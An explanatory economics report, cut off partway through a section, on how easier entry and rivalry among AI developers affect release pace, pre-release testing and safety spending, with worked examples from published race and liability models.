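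A firm that has closed cannot fix a faulty product or pay compensation. A high failure rate among entrants is therefore a safety problem for products that need regular repairs, such as software with security flaws, even if the firms harmed nobody while they were open.

The reform made registration easier without removing safety checks. It did not apply to industries that require special permits, so it is not evidence of what would happen if a government dropped pre-market approval. Its economic effect was also limited, at roughly 4,500 additional firms and 17,500 jobs over two years. VoxEU's column on the reform, *Prometheus unbound?*, calls the benefits modest and warns economists against overselling such policies.

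Portugal cut its registration fee by more than 80 percent, and the number of firms rose 17 percent. In the United States, first funding rounds shrank by a much smaller percentage, while the number of funded start-ups rose about 45 percent. The results probably differ because a registration fee is a small part of the cost of opening a shop, whereas the first round pays for most of what a start-up does before it knows whether its product works. A lower barrier is therefore likely to have a larger effect when it removes a larger share of the money an entrant must risk before its first useful result. Lower model fees can make a big difference to someone building an AI app alone, but they do little for a company that must order computing capacity a year ahead.

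### Why more rivalry need not mean more innovation

Easier entry usually increases competition, which can either encourage or discourage innovation. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studied 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Its measure of competition was 1 minus the industry's average profit margin, so a value of 1 means that firms make no profit beyond their costs, including the cost of capital.

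Patenting rose with competition until the competition measure reached about 0.95, which corresponds to a margin of 5 percent, then fell as competition increased further. The rise and the fall come from firms in different positions.

If two firms have equally good technology and competition is mild, each might earn 10, while a firm that pulls ahead would earn 20, so innovation is worth 10. Under fierce competition, a price war leaves each with 1, but a firm that pulls ahead might still earn 18, so innovation is worth 17. Competition encourages these firms to innovate because it reduces the profit from staying level more than the profit from pulling ahead.

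Now suppose a firm lags behind a leader and earns nothing. If it catches up, it will share the market on equal terms, which is worth 10 under mild competition but only 1 under fierce competition. Fiercer competition therefore discourages this firm by reducing the reward for catching up.

The discouraging effect eventually outweighs the encouraging one because competition also changes how many firms are level with their rivals and how many are ahead or behind. Evenly matched firms innovate hard when competition is fierce, and sooner or later one of them pulls ahead. Very competitive economies therefore have more industries with a leader and a laggard, and the laggard has little reason to innovate.

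Innovation can also affect competition, since a firm with a great invention may drive out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore used events that changed competition for other reasons, such as privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the creation of the European single market, and the curve kept its shape. It also kept its shape when they replaced patents with research spending, but they had far fewer data, and that estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Neither patents nor research spending records when products reached users, so the curve cannot show whether firms released them too early.

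In AI, the leading closed developers resemble the firms that are level with each other, and have a strong reason to escape price competition by building something better. A newcomer trying to catch up is in the laggard's position, and falling prices reduce what it can hope to earn. According to Báo Mới's *Cuộc đua AI Trung Quốc tăng tốc*, a Vietnamese report on the Chinese market, each new generation of models pushes prices to a new low. That should discourage followers, yet Chinese developers have kept releasing models. Some have other ways to profit from them. Alibaba, for example, builds its models into its cloud business to keep customers there.

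### How fast AI developers release models

The most widely reported figure on the pace of AI releases is the Japanese newspaper Nikkei's count of 16 new models from 10 leading Chinese companies in September 2026. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* describes DeepSeek and Xiaomi as leading the surge. The count includes models that generate images and speech but excludes products that improve on another company's model, according to *不聽美企喊放慢？*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

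A total like this is easier to interpret as the average time between one firm's releases. Ten firms over 30 days make 300 firm-days, and dividing by 16 models gives one release per firm every 19 days. The table applies the same calculation to other counts. The figures for eight Chinese firms come from BenchLM, a model-testing site cited in the Taiwanese report. Those for nine firms come from Fong's newspaper column *China's AI boom triggers global tech realignment*, and those for US firms come from NDTV.

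| Firms and models counted | Period in 2026 | Models | Average gap between one firm's releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Chinese firms, language models | January–March | 2 | 360 days |
| Eight Chinese firms, language models | April–June | 17 | 43 days |
| Eight Chinese firms, language models | July–September | 20 | 37 days |
| Nine Chinese firms, "next-generation" models only | 70 days in summer | 10 | 63 days |
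| Ten Chinese firms, new models of all kinds | September | 16 | 19 days |
| Leading US firms (five named), including variants and sub-tiers | September | At least 10–12 | About 15 days or less |

The average gap for Chinese firms in the third quarter could be 19, 37 or 63 days, depending on which models are counted and over what period. The jump from 2 models to 17 between the first two quarters is so abrupt that it may partly reflect how BenchLM records releases. The later rise from 17 to 20 is much smaller and more believable.

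BenchLM also counted 59 models from US companies between January and September, compared with 39 from the eight Chinese companies. That is a new American model every four or five days, but the average gap between each company's releases can't be calculated without the number of companies. The September figures also don't show that Chinese firms released more models than American ones, because NDTV's rough American count includes variants and Nikkei's count covers twice as many companies as NDTV names.

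Individual developers' releases also suggest a fast pace. Fong's summer column compared Chinese models with two American leaders, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both American models had successors by 22 September. That summer's Chinese models included DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. DeepSeek then released V4.1-Flash on 10 September, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3-FlashX on 18 September.

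### What release counts miss

The two September models from DeepSeek and Z.ai were lightweight versions, designed to be cheap and fast. Demand for these has grown because agents process so many tokens, and Alibaba, Xiaomi and MiniMax released similar models that month. A developer can release one without advancing the frontier, so counting it like a flagship model exaggerates progress. Báo Mới reports "model fatigue" among developers and businesses, and an analyst it quotes thinks customers now respond only to real gains in ability or large price cuts.

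Official registers can have the opposite problem. Since 2023, developers in China have had to file public-facing AI models with regulators before launch. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 of these filings and found that they record families of models rather than versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share an entry. The register also includes services that run another company's model without changing it. It is therefore a better measure of how many organisations offer AI to the public than of how often they update it. Few developers filed again when they updated a model, so the rule can delay a firm's first release while hardly affecting the pace of later ones.

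Release dates are also a poor guide to how long a company has had a model. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna about an hour after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Nobody can train a model in an hour, so OpenAI must have had both ready, or nearly ready, beforehand. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If it shortens that period from six months to three, its releases will speed up for a while even though its research has not. This matters for safety because the developer may do most of its testing during those months.

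The interval between releases is a poor measure of testing time. A company with three teams working in parallel can release a model every month and still spend three months testing each one. Finding out whether faster releases leave less time for testing requires knowing when each model finished training as well as when it was released.

### What else speeds up releases

Even a perfect count would not show how much of the pace comes from easy entry, because developers also have more computing power. Anthropic's computing bill, for instance, nearly quadrupled in a year. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with about 2.4 trillion in its August flagship. More computing power lets a company run more experiments at once, but if every leading model needs more of it, newcomers find it harder to enter.

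Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. This speeds up incumbents and also makes entry cheaper, so it is hard to separate the effect of easier entry on experimentation from the effect of better algorithms. AI systems can also help with the research itself. Xiaomi streamed the training of its MiMo-V2.6 model live in September and presented this as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems raise their own abilities without direct human involvement. The companies with the best models may gain most from such help, which could speed up their work even without new rivals.

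One way to start separating these causes is to treat total releases as the number of firms multiplied by the number of releases per firm. Suppose 8 firms release 2 models each per quarter, and a year later 12 firms release 3 each, raising the quarterly total from 16 to 36. Four additional firms at the old pace would account for 8 of the 20 extra models, and the faster pace at the original 8 firms would account for another 8. The remaining 4 come from the four additional firms each releasing one more model than the old pace.

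BenchLM's count appears to follow the same eight Chinese companies throughout, so new entrants cannot explain the rise from 17 models to 20. The threat of entry may still have sped up the existing firms, but so may cheaper training or more computing power. Ewens and colleagues could isolate the effect of cloud computing because it helped some sectors and not others. An equally firm estimate for AI would need a similar event that made entry cheaper for some developers but not others.

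## Working out whether rivalry will make firms release too early

Whether a firm released too soon depends on what it would have learned by waiting, which release counts cannot show. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now or spend a period testing it first. In the model, rivalry can make both firms release earlier than would be best for the two together, but it can also make each wait for the other to release first.

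### One firm deciding alone

The model has two periods, and δ is the weight on the second relative to the first. The product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period it is on sale and gives consumers a further benefit C. An unsafe product causes a disaster as soon as people use it, doing harm D, of which the firm pays L in liability. The firm then withdraws the product, so the harm stops. Releasing at once is therefore worth (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL to the firm.

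A firm that waits tests its product during the first period and releases it in the second if the test finds no problem. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, and it catches an unsafe one with probability β. Testing first is worth δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L].

Let λ be 0.4, L be 2 and δ be 1. Releasing now is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.40. With a test that catches 60 percent of unsafe products, waiting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.28, so the firm releases now. If the test catches 90 percent, waiting is worth 0.52, so the firm tests first. Better tests raise the value of waiting, and the firm switches to testing first once the test catches more than 75 percent.

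On these numbers, a firm that releases at once expects to lose 0.2 in the first period (0.6 − 0.8). It accepts the loss because it will sell for two periods if the product is safe. If λ were below 1/(1 + L), which is one third here, the firm would expect a profit in the first period too, and would release at once however good the tests were. So rivalry can change the release date only when an early release starts with an expected loss.

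### The liability that aligns firm and society

Society's payoffs have the same form as the firm's, with 1 + C in place of the profit of 1 and D in place of L. Releasing now is worth (1 − λ)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − λD to society. Dividing by 1 + C gives (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λD/(1 + C), which equals the firm's payoff if L = D/(1 + C). The same is true of testing first. With that liability, every option is worth 1 + C times as much to society as to the firm, so both rank the options the same way.

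For example, if C is 1 and D is 4, the formula gives the liability of 2 used above. Society gains 0.80 from immediate release and 0.56 from waiting for the 60 percent test, twice the firm's gains of 0.40 and 0.28.

The right liability is smaller than the harm because the firm does not collect the whole benefit. If it had to pay for the full harm of 4, it would expect to lose 0.40 by releasing now and 0.04 by testing first, so it would never release, and society would miss a gain of 0.80.

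Too little liability causes the opposite mistake. If D were 10, L should be 5. A firm that still paid only 2 would release at once with the 60 percent test, and the expected loss to society would be 1.6. It would be best for society if that product stayed off the market. To apply the formula, a court would have to estimate both D and C, and neither is easy to measure for a new technology.

### Two firms with perfect tests

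With two firms, the model needs two more numbers. The first is ρ, the correlation between the firms' risks. At 0 the risks are independent, and at 1 the products are either both safe or both unsafe. The second is k, the share of the market a firm keeps when its rival arrives, if it alone released in the first period and its product proved safe. It lies between 0.5 and 1, and was 0.7 for the messaging apps that settled at 70 to 30. Otherwise, when both firms sell, they split the market evenly and each takes half the profit or liability.

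If λ stays at 0.4, L at 2 and δ at 1, the tests are perfect and ρ is 0.5, then the chance that both products are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ) = 0.48. Each firm has a 0.12 chance of being the only one with a safe product, and the chance that neither product is safe is 0.28.

If both firms wait, neither ever releases an unsafe product. Each earns 0.5 when both products are safe and 1 when only its own is, for an average of 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.36. If both release immediately, each earns 1 over the two periods when both products are safe, and 1.5 when only its own is, because the rival leaves after the first period. Each loses 1 when its own product is unsafe. The average is then 0.48 × 1 + 0.12 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.26.

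A firm that releases alone expects 0.48(1 + k) + 0.12 × 2 − 0.4 × 2, and the firm that waits expects 0.48(1 − k) + 0.12. An outcome is stable if neither firm could gain by changing only its own decision.

| Expected profit of each firm | k = 0.6 | k = 0.8 | k = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Both release | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Releases while the rival waits | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
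| Waits while the rival releases | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Stable outcome | Both wait | Either of these two | Both release |

When k is 0.95, a firm earns more by releasing, whatever its rival does. It earns 0.38 instead of 0.36 if the rival waits, and 0.26 instead of 0.14 if the rival releases. Both firms therefore release and earn 0.26 each, although each would have earned 0.36 if both had waited. In this race to the bottom, the firms release too early for their joint interest, and for society's as well if liability follows the formula. With C at 1 and D at 4, society gets 1.04 instead of 1.44.

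When k is 0.8, a firm will do whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is waiting or releasing. Choi and colleagues call this case a race driven by the fear of missing out. On the table's figures, a firm should release if it thinks its rival is more than 56 percent likely to do so. If k rises to 0.9, a chance of just over 8 percent is enough.

When tests are perfect, whether firms rush depends on the gain from getting ahead, which is δ times the chance that both products are safe, times (k − 0.5). If that gain is larger than the expected first-period loss, which is 0.2 here, only rushing is stable. If it is smaller than half the loss, which is each firm's share when both release together, only waiting is stable. Between these limits, which correspond to k values of about 0.71 and 0.92 in this example, either outcome can persist.

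Firms are more likely to rush when their risks are closely linked. An early lead in market share helps a firm only if both products turn out safe, since otherwise one firm leaves the market, and linked risks make it more likely that both are safe. In this example, rushing would be the only stable outcome for any k above about 0.83 if the risks were identical, but for no value of k if they were independent. Firms that build on the same underlying model face nearly identical risks.

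The quality of the tests also determines whether rushing is a mistake. With ρ at 0.5, the two firms together gain by waiting only if the tests catch more than about 86 percent of unsafe products. If the tests catch 60 percent, each firm expects a payoff of 0.11 from waiting and 0.26 from releasing at once. Competition therefore makes AI firms release too early by their own joint standard only if more testing would catch most of the dangerous products. By society's standard, releasing early can be a mistake even with weaker tests. Choi and colleagues show that society is better off if both firms wait, provided the harm is large enough and the second period does not count for much more than the first.

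### When each firm waits for the other

Now suppose the risks are identical, the tests catch 80 percent of unsafe products, and k is only 0.55. One firm's release will show both firms whether their products are safe. If both release, each expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If both wait, each expects about 0.16, because an unsafe product may still pass the test.

If only one firm releases, it expects 0.13, and its rival, which watches, expects 0.27. Each firm therefore prefers to wait whatever the other does, so both wait and expect 0.16. The release then comes later than is best for the two firms together, and also later than is best for society if liability follows the formula. The firms are free-riding, since each wants to learn from the other's release without paying for any accident it causes.

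A larger first-mover advantage solves this problem. In this example, one firm releases early once k passes about 0.59, and both do once it passes 0.67. One early release is enough, because it yields the same total profit as two when the risks are identical. A first-mover advantage can therefore produce useful information when tests are mediocre, even though it causes a harmful rush when tests are excellent.

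Watching a rival helps a firm only if the result might change its decision. With λ at 0.4 and ρ at 0.5, as before, the chance that a firm's product is unsafe rises from 40 to 70 percent if its rival's proves unsafe. If the firm's product has passed a test that catches 90 percent of unsafe products, the firm would then put the risk at about 19 percent and still release. If the test catches only 60 percent, it would put the risk at 48 percent and not release. Firms with weak tests and similar products therefore have the most to learn from each other's accidents.

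Even when two firms' risks are unrelated, one may hold back because it would have the whole market to itself if the other released first, failed and left. This reason to wait matters most when releasing first would bring little lasting advantage.

Choi and colleagues also map which failure to expect as the risk grows, with L and δ both set to 1. Firms tend to rush at risks just above 50 percent and to release too little at somewhat higher risks. The risk at which one failure gives way to the other depends on k, and is 60 percent when k is 0.75. Above a risk of about 73 percent, no firm would release early, with or without a rival. Where the map shows a failure, it occurs for some combinations of test accuracy and correlation, but not all. Choi and colleagues assume that firms settle on the better outcome when two are stable, so the fear of missing out would make firms rush in more cases than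 the map shows.

Oil companies face a similar choice, since one firm's well shows its neighbours what may lie under their own licence areas. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, showed in theory that firms tend to drill too much if they think an area is promising and too little if they do not. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* uses data on offshore drilling to estimate the cost of waiting for other firms' results. Removing the incentive to free-ride would raise the industry's surplus by an estimated 52 percent, and letting information flow perfectly between firms would raise it by 24 percent.

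These estimates are good evidence that firms wait to learn from rivals when the stakes are high. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because the firm that drills a dry well bears the main cost itself.

### What easier entry might change

The model has exactly two firms and no cost of entry, so its implications for entry barriers have to be inferred. The clearest link is through k, which is low when later entrants can easily win customers. The first mover then keeps little extra share and has less reason to rush. In the main example, both firms wait if k is below 0.71.

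Lower barriers to entry reduce the reward for releasing first if they make customers more willing to switch. Cheaper computing or cheaper models may let ten more firms build a rival product without making customers more willing to switch. The reward for releasing first then stays as large as before, and more firms can compete for it.

Nobody has measured k for AI directly. Choi and colleagues say it could be high because users' corrections improve a model, a lab can use its best model to build the next one, and an assistant that has learned a customer's habits is hard to replace. They also cite the economists Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the advantage from user data weakens when rivals can obtain similar data or when learning soon levels off.

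Usage data give mixed evidence about k. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found frequent turnover among the leading models, which would be surprising if k were close to 1. They also found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model. The turnover is more informative here, because a firm that uses one model at a time may still replace it next month.

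A growing market does not by itself remove the reason to rush. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all been gaining users, although this may not last as growth slows. Suppose the market doubles in the second period, the early firm keeps 80 percent of the original customers, and the new customers split evenly between the two firms. The early firm's share falls to 65 percent, but the market is twice as large, so its gain from having been first is the same as it would be without growth. If new customers tend to follow the leader, the gain is larger.

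Easier entry may also raise ρ, because newcomers that build on the same open-weight model share its flaws. With perfect tests, a ρ of 0.5 and a k of 0.9, it is still stable for both firms to wait. If a shared model lowers k to 0.85 but raises ρ to 1, rushing is the only stable outcome, because the effect of more similar products outweighs that of a smaller first-mover advantage.

The effect of the number of firms is harder to infer. With more firms, each bears a smaller part of the first-period loss if all of them release, but competes for a smaller prize. Each firm also finds it harder to trust that all its rivals will wait. If each of ten rivals has an independent 10 percent chance of releasing early, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. Easy entry therefore most clearly reduces the pressure to rush when customers switch freely, products differ in their flaws and the number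 of serious rivals stays small.

### How much depends on the assumptions

For AI, the most important assumption is that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. If the product did the same damage again in the second period, and the firm had to pay again, immediate release would be worth −0.40 to the single firm instead of 0.40. In the two-firm example, releasing together would be worth −0.20 to each firm. Irreversible harm would then restrain the firms more than reversible harm.

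That restraint depends on the firms' ability to pay. A firm that went bankrupt after the first payment would still value immediate release at 0.40, while the damage to everyone else continued.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms facing a possible disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms continually choose how fast to develop their technology, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Both firms face the risk of disaster once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep to the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. When it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium.

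A simplified version shows how large the risk has to be before the firms gain from restraint. Suppose profits grow by 4 percent a year if both firms race and 2 percent if both pace themselves, and firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5 times current annual profit. Racing with a constant 1 percent annual risk of disaster is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04 + 0.01), or about 14.3 times, but at a 3 percent risk it is worth only about 11.1 times. Pacing is better for the firms once the annual risk exceeds 2 percent. It could be better for society at a much lower risk, because the calculation counts only lost profits.

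Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that abandons it can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

The risk of a shared catastrophe does not restrain rivals if coming second is almost as bad. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a nearly winner-takes-all race between nations to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). In this race, the country that comes second has no chance of controlling the technology, so racing remains rational even if the leader would probably lose control of it too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a follower still earns profits and can catch up. The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything may fit a contest for military dominance, but it fits today's commercial AI market poorly because the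 leading model changes often.

A second assumption is that both firms know λ and agree on it. In the running example, a firm that puts the risk at 40 percent expects a loss in the first period, while one that puts it at 30 percent expects a profit and releases at once. Few developers could estimate the risk of a new frontier model to within ten percentage points. If two firms disagree, the more optimistic one releases first. With k at 0.8, its release could then lead the cautious firm to release too, since that firm expects 0.26 from releasing and 0.22 from waiting.

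The model also assumes that firms find out within one period if a product is unsafe. If the harm takes years to appear, firms learn little from an early release in time to act on it. Watching a rival is less useful for the same reason. A product that has been on sale for a year without an accident may still be unsafe.

Finally, the basic model leaves out price competition by assuming that two firms divide the profit that one would earn. Price competition weakens the incentive to rush, because it makes a share of the market worth less. If price cuts reduce total profit by a tenth whenever both firms sell, then in the example with perfect tests, the value of k above which rushing becomes possible rises from 0.71 to 0.80, and the value above which it is the only stable outcome rises from 0.92 to 0.96.

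Choi and colleagues find that, with imperfect tests, price competition can make a harmful rush more likely when the first-mover advantage is strong and the risk is moderate. Price competition lowers profits, which weakens each firm's own incentive to release early but weakens the pair's joint incentive more. In some cases where releasing early together would have been profitable without price competition, the pair would now do better to wait, yet both firms still release early. The model takes λ as given, so it leaves out whether competition changes how much firms spend on making their products safer.

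### When delay is best for society

Rivalry matters less if a fast release is best for society anyway, and economists disagree about when it is. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the best rollout of a transformative technology takes decades. The example starts with a 20 percent chance of an eventual disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology by then would be unable to switch back. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output.

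Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is still to come, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. A sector should adopt the technology when the gain from using it today exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Faster growth lengthens the wait because it also raises the potential damage, and because the loss from a short delay is small compared with such a rich future.

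In this model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

Their timetable assumes that people learn about a technology's harms as time passes, even if nobody is using it. They reason that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans works out how the best early rollout changes if people discover harms only through use. The table compares each case with one in which nobody learns anything before the second period.

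| How society learns about the harm | Society can withdraw the technology | Society cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| From using it | Release sooner | Slower if expected benefits exceed expected damage; sooner if they fall only a little short |
| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Slower if expected benefits exceed expected damage; otherwise no change |

Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, would therefore slow down a promising technology that society cannot take back. The two analyses differ most when use is the main source of knowledge about a technology and withdrawal is easy. Choi and colleagues' basic model is close to that case, because release reveals everything and the firm can withdraw an unsafe product, so only accurate tests justify delaying release.

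Gans also suggests how to tell which kind of learning applies. Laboratory tests work well if a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as building materials mostly do, but they can mislead when people adapt to the product. For example, a study that covers only the first month of using an AI tutor may show that it discourages students and miss that they later learn to use it well.

Acemoglu and Lensman accept part of this criticism. They say that early use in a few sectors could be a way to learn, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation or other factors prevented misuse. Their figure of 40 to 60 years is best read as an illustration of how much irreversibility can matter, because the risk, the damage and the speed of learning are all rough guesses.

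A regulator will often not know whether a firm will learn more from use or from time. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways a firm might learn. The limit caps how far the firm may scale up in each period, and the firm may always go slower. Koh and Sanguanmoo study only one firm, so they do not address the fear of being overtaken. In the two-firm example, though, a cap that kept both products off the market in the first period would give each firm 0.36 instead of 0.26, even when k is 0.95.

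## Working out how rivalry changes spending on safety

Economic models differ on how rivals affect a firm's spending on safety. In some, each new rival makes products more dangerous, while in others, competing firms spend more on safety than they would if they could agree to spend less. The effect depends mainly on whether speed or safety wins customers, and on who pays for accidents.

### Two imaginary races with opposite results

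A made-up example shows how rivals can make a product more dangerous. Each of n firms has one unit of resources and spends s of it on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's probability of winning the market equals its share of all the firms' spending on speed. The winner's product fails with probability s. The winner earns 1 if its product works and nothing if it fails, and the other firms earn nothing.

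If a firm's rivals have a combined speed of R, the firm expects to earn s(1 − s)/(s + R). Extra speed raises its chance of winning but lowers the chance that its product works. The firm does best where these two effects, measured in proportion, cancel out:

1/s − 1/(s + R) = 1/(1 − s)

When all firms choose the same speed, R equals (n − 1)s. The condition becomes (n − 1)/(ns) = 1/(1 − s), which gives s = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

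The risk of failure is therefore 33 percent with two firms, 40 percent with three and 44 percent with five. It never exceeds 50 percent, because a firm with countless rivals hardly affects the total speed of all firms, and s(1 − s) is largest when s is one half. A firm with no rivals would win at any speed, so it would spend almost everything on safety. In a race like this, most of the risk from easier entry therefore comes from ending a monopoly. The first rival adds about 33 percentage points, the second adds 7, and the next two add 4 between them.

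Liability can matter more than the number of firms. If a winner whose product fails has to pay L, each firm slows down by a factor of 1 + L. When L equals the prize of 1, five firms produce a risk of 22 percent, compared with 33 percent for two firms with no liability.

If buyers can instead see how likely each product is to fail, and a firm's share of them is proportional to its safety, 1 − s, then more rivals make the product safer. Speed still benefits a firm, because it adds features that make a working product worth s. With n firms, each chooses s = n/(3n − 1), so the risk of failure is 50 percent with one firm, 40 percent with two and 36 percent with five. The risk is highest with one firm because a monopolist has no customers to lose to a safer competitor.

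### The leader's margin

Race models of AI safety began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) by Bova, Müller and Harack describes how that model works. Teams differ in capability, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to another, from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

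If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and chooses safety S. The second team could win by setting its own safety just below S − 0.2. Winning that way would be worth about S − 0.2 to it, and losing is worth (1 − e)S, so it prefers to lose if S is no higher than 0.2/e. With e at 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.4 and still win, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4, the chance would be 20 percent.

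More teams make disaster more likely because the best two are usually closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 0.5, the average risk is 42 percent with two teams, 53 percent with three and 67 percent with five. But two evenly matched teams can be more dangerous than five with one far ahead, so the number of teams alone is an unreliable guide to the risk.

The risk also depends on how much of the prize the winner keeps. Bova and colleagues add a pledge to give part of it away. If the winner gives half to causes that every team values as much as its own winnings, this has the same effect as halving e. The leader with a margin of 0.2 can then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

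### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

A different kind of race model starts from firms' resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

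Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, and a disaster does 100 of harm to every firm, whoever caused it. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, winning is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and losing to an equally risky rival is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if a rival is racing, the firm expects less harm from winning than from losing. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda says this is why firms "may as well participate".

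Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety because each developer can spend more on both speed and safety. Cheaper computing could therefore give existing developers more to spend, which may improve safety if there are few of them, but also let in new developers, which makes the race riskier.

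Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer course, because its rivals then slow down too. The same happens in the two-firm race from the start of this section. If one firm commits to a speed of 0.28 instead of 0.33, the other does best by slowing to 0.32. The committing firm's expected payoff rises from 0.333 to 0.337, but its rival's rises to 0.363, so each would rather the other committed first. Laboratory experiments on races can test whether people respond this way.

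Firms in these models choose once and cannot react to what others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk of disaster outweighs the gain from advancing while the rival stands still. For example, if another month of progress would raise all future profits by 2 percent but carries a 3 percent risk of disaster, both firms have already stopped. The argument also works for more than two firms. However, if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes. The conclusion that firms will race for a prize worth less than nothing therefore depends on their being unable to watch each other closely.

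### Separating the prize from the shared danger

Racing firms cut safety both because speed may win the prize and because others bear much of the danger the firms create. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the size of each effect in a model of AI labs that choose how much of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, and slower progress gives that research more time to work.

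The calculation starts from a scenario in which three racing labs have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure is an assumption, so the differences between the rows below are more informative than the values themselves.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race | 75% |
| Two labs race | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 81% |
| Three labs race, and arriving early matters half as much for winning | 49% |
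| Three labs race, and each counts all the danger that its own research adds | 33% |
| Three labs choose separately, and arriving early does not help a lab win | 12% |
| Three labs follow the common pace that is best for them jointly | 6% |

Halving the advantage of arriving early reduces the risk about as much as removing one of the three labs. Removing that advantage completely reduces it more than making each lab count all the danger it adds. The share of the risk that Gan attributes to the advantage depends on which of those two changes comes first, because each effect strengthens the other. A lab that ignores most of the danger has less reason to hold back from pursuing the advantage.

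Each new lab in this model brings its own computing power, so the industry's resources grow. The table assumes that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five.

In Gan's model, when there are two labs, a small slowdown by one always leads the other to slow down a little. When there are four, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than eight times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. Otherwise they speed up. More entrants may therefore make it harder for a careful firm to get its rivals to slow down too.

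Higher safety spending also reduces risk less than it seems to. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the racing labs would raise their spending on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would still fall to 54 percent, but it would fall further if the labs did not speed up.

### When firms pay for their own accidents

Competition can increase safety spending when accidents cost the firm that sells the product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its AI to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency, not the provider, loses customers or pays a penalty.

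The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add safety training of its own before competing for customers. More safety data means fewer accidents, though each extra batch helps less than the last.

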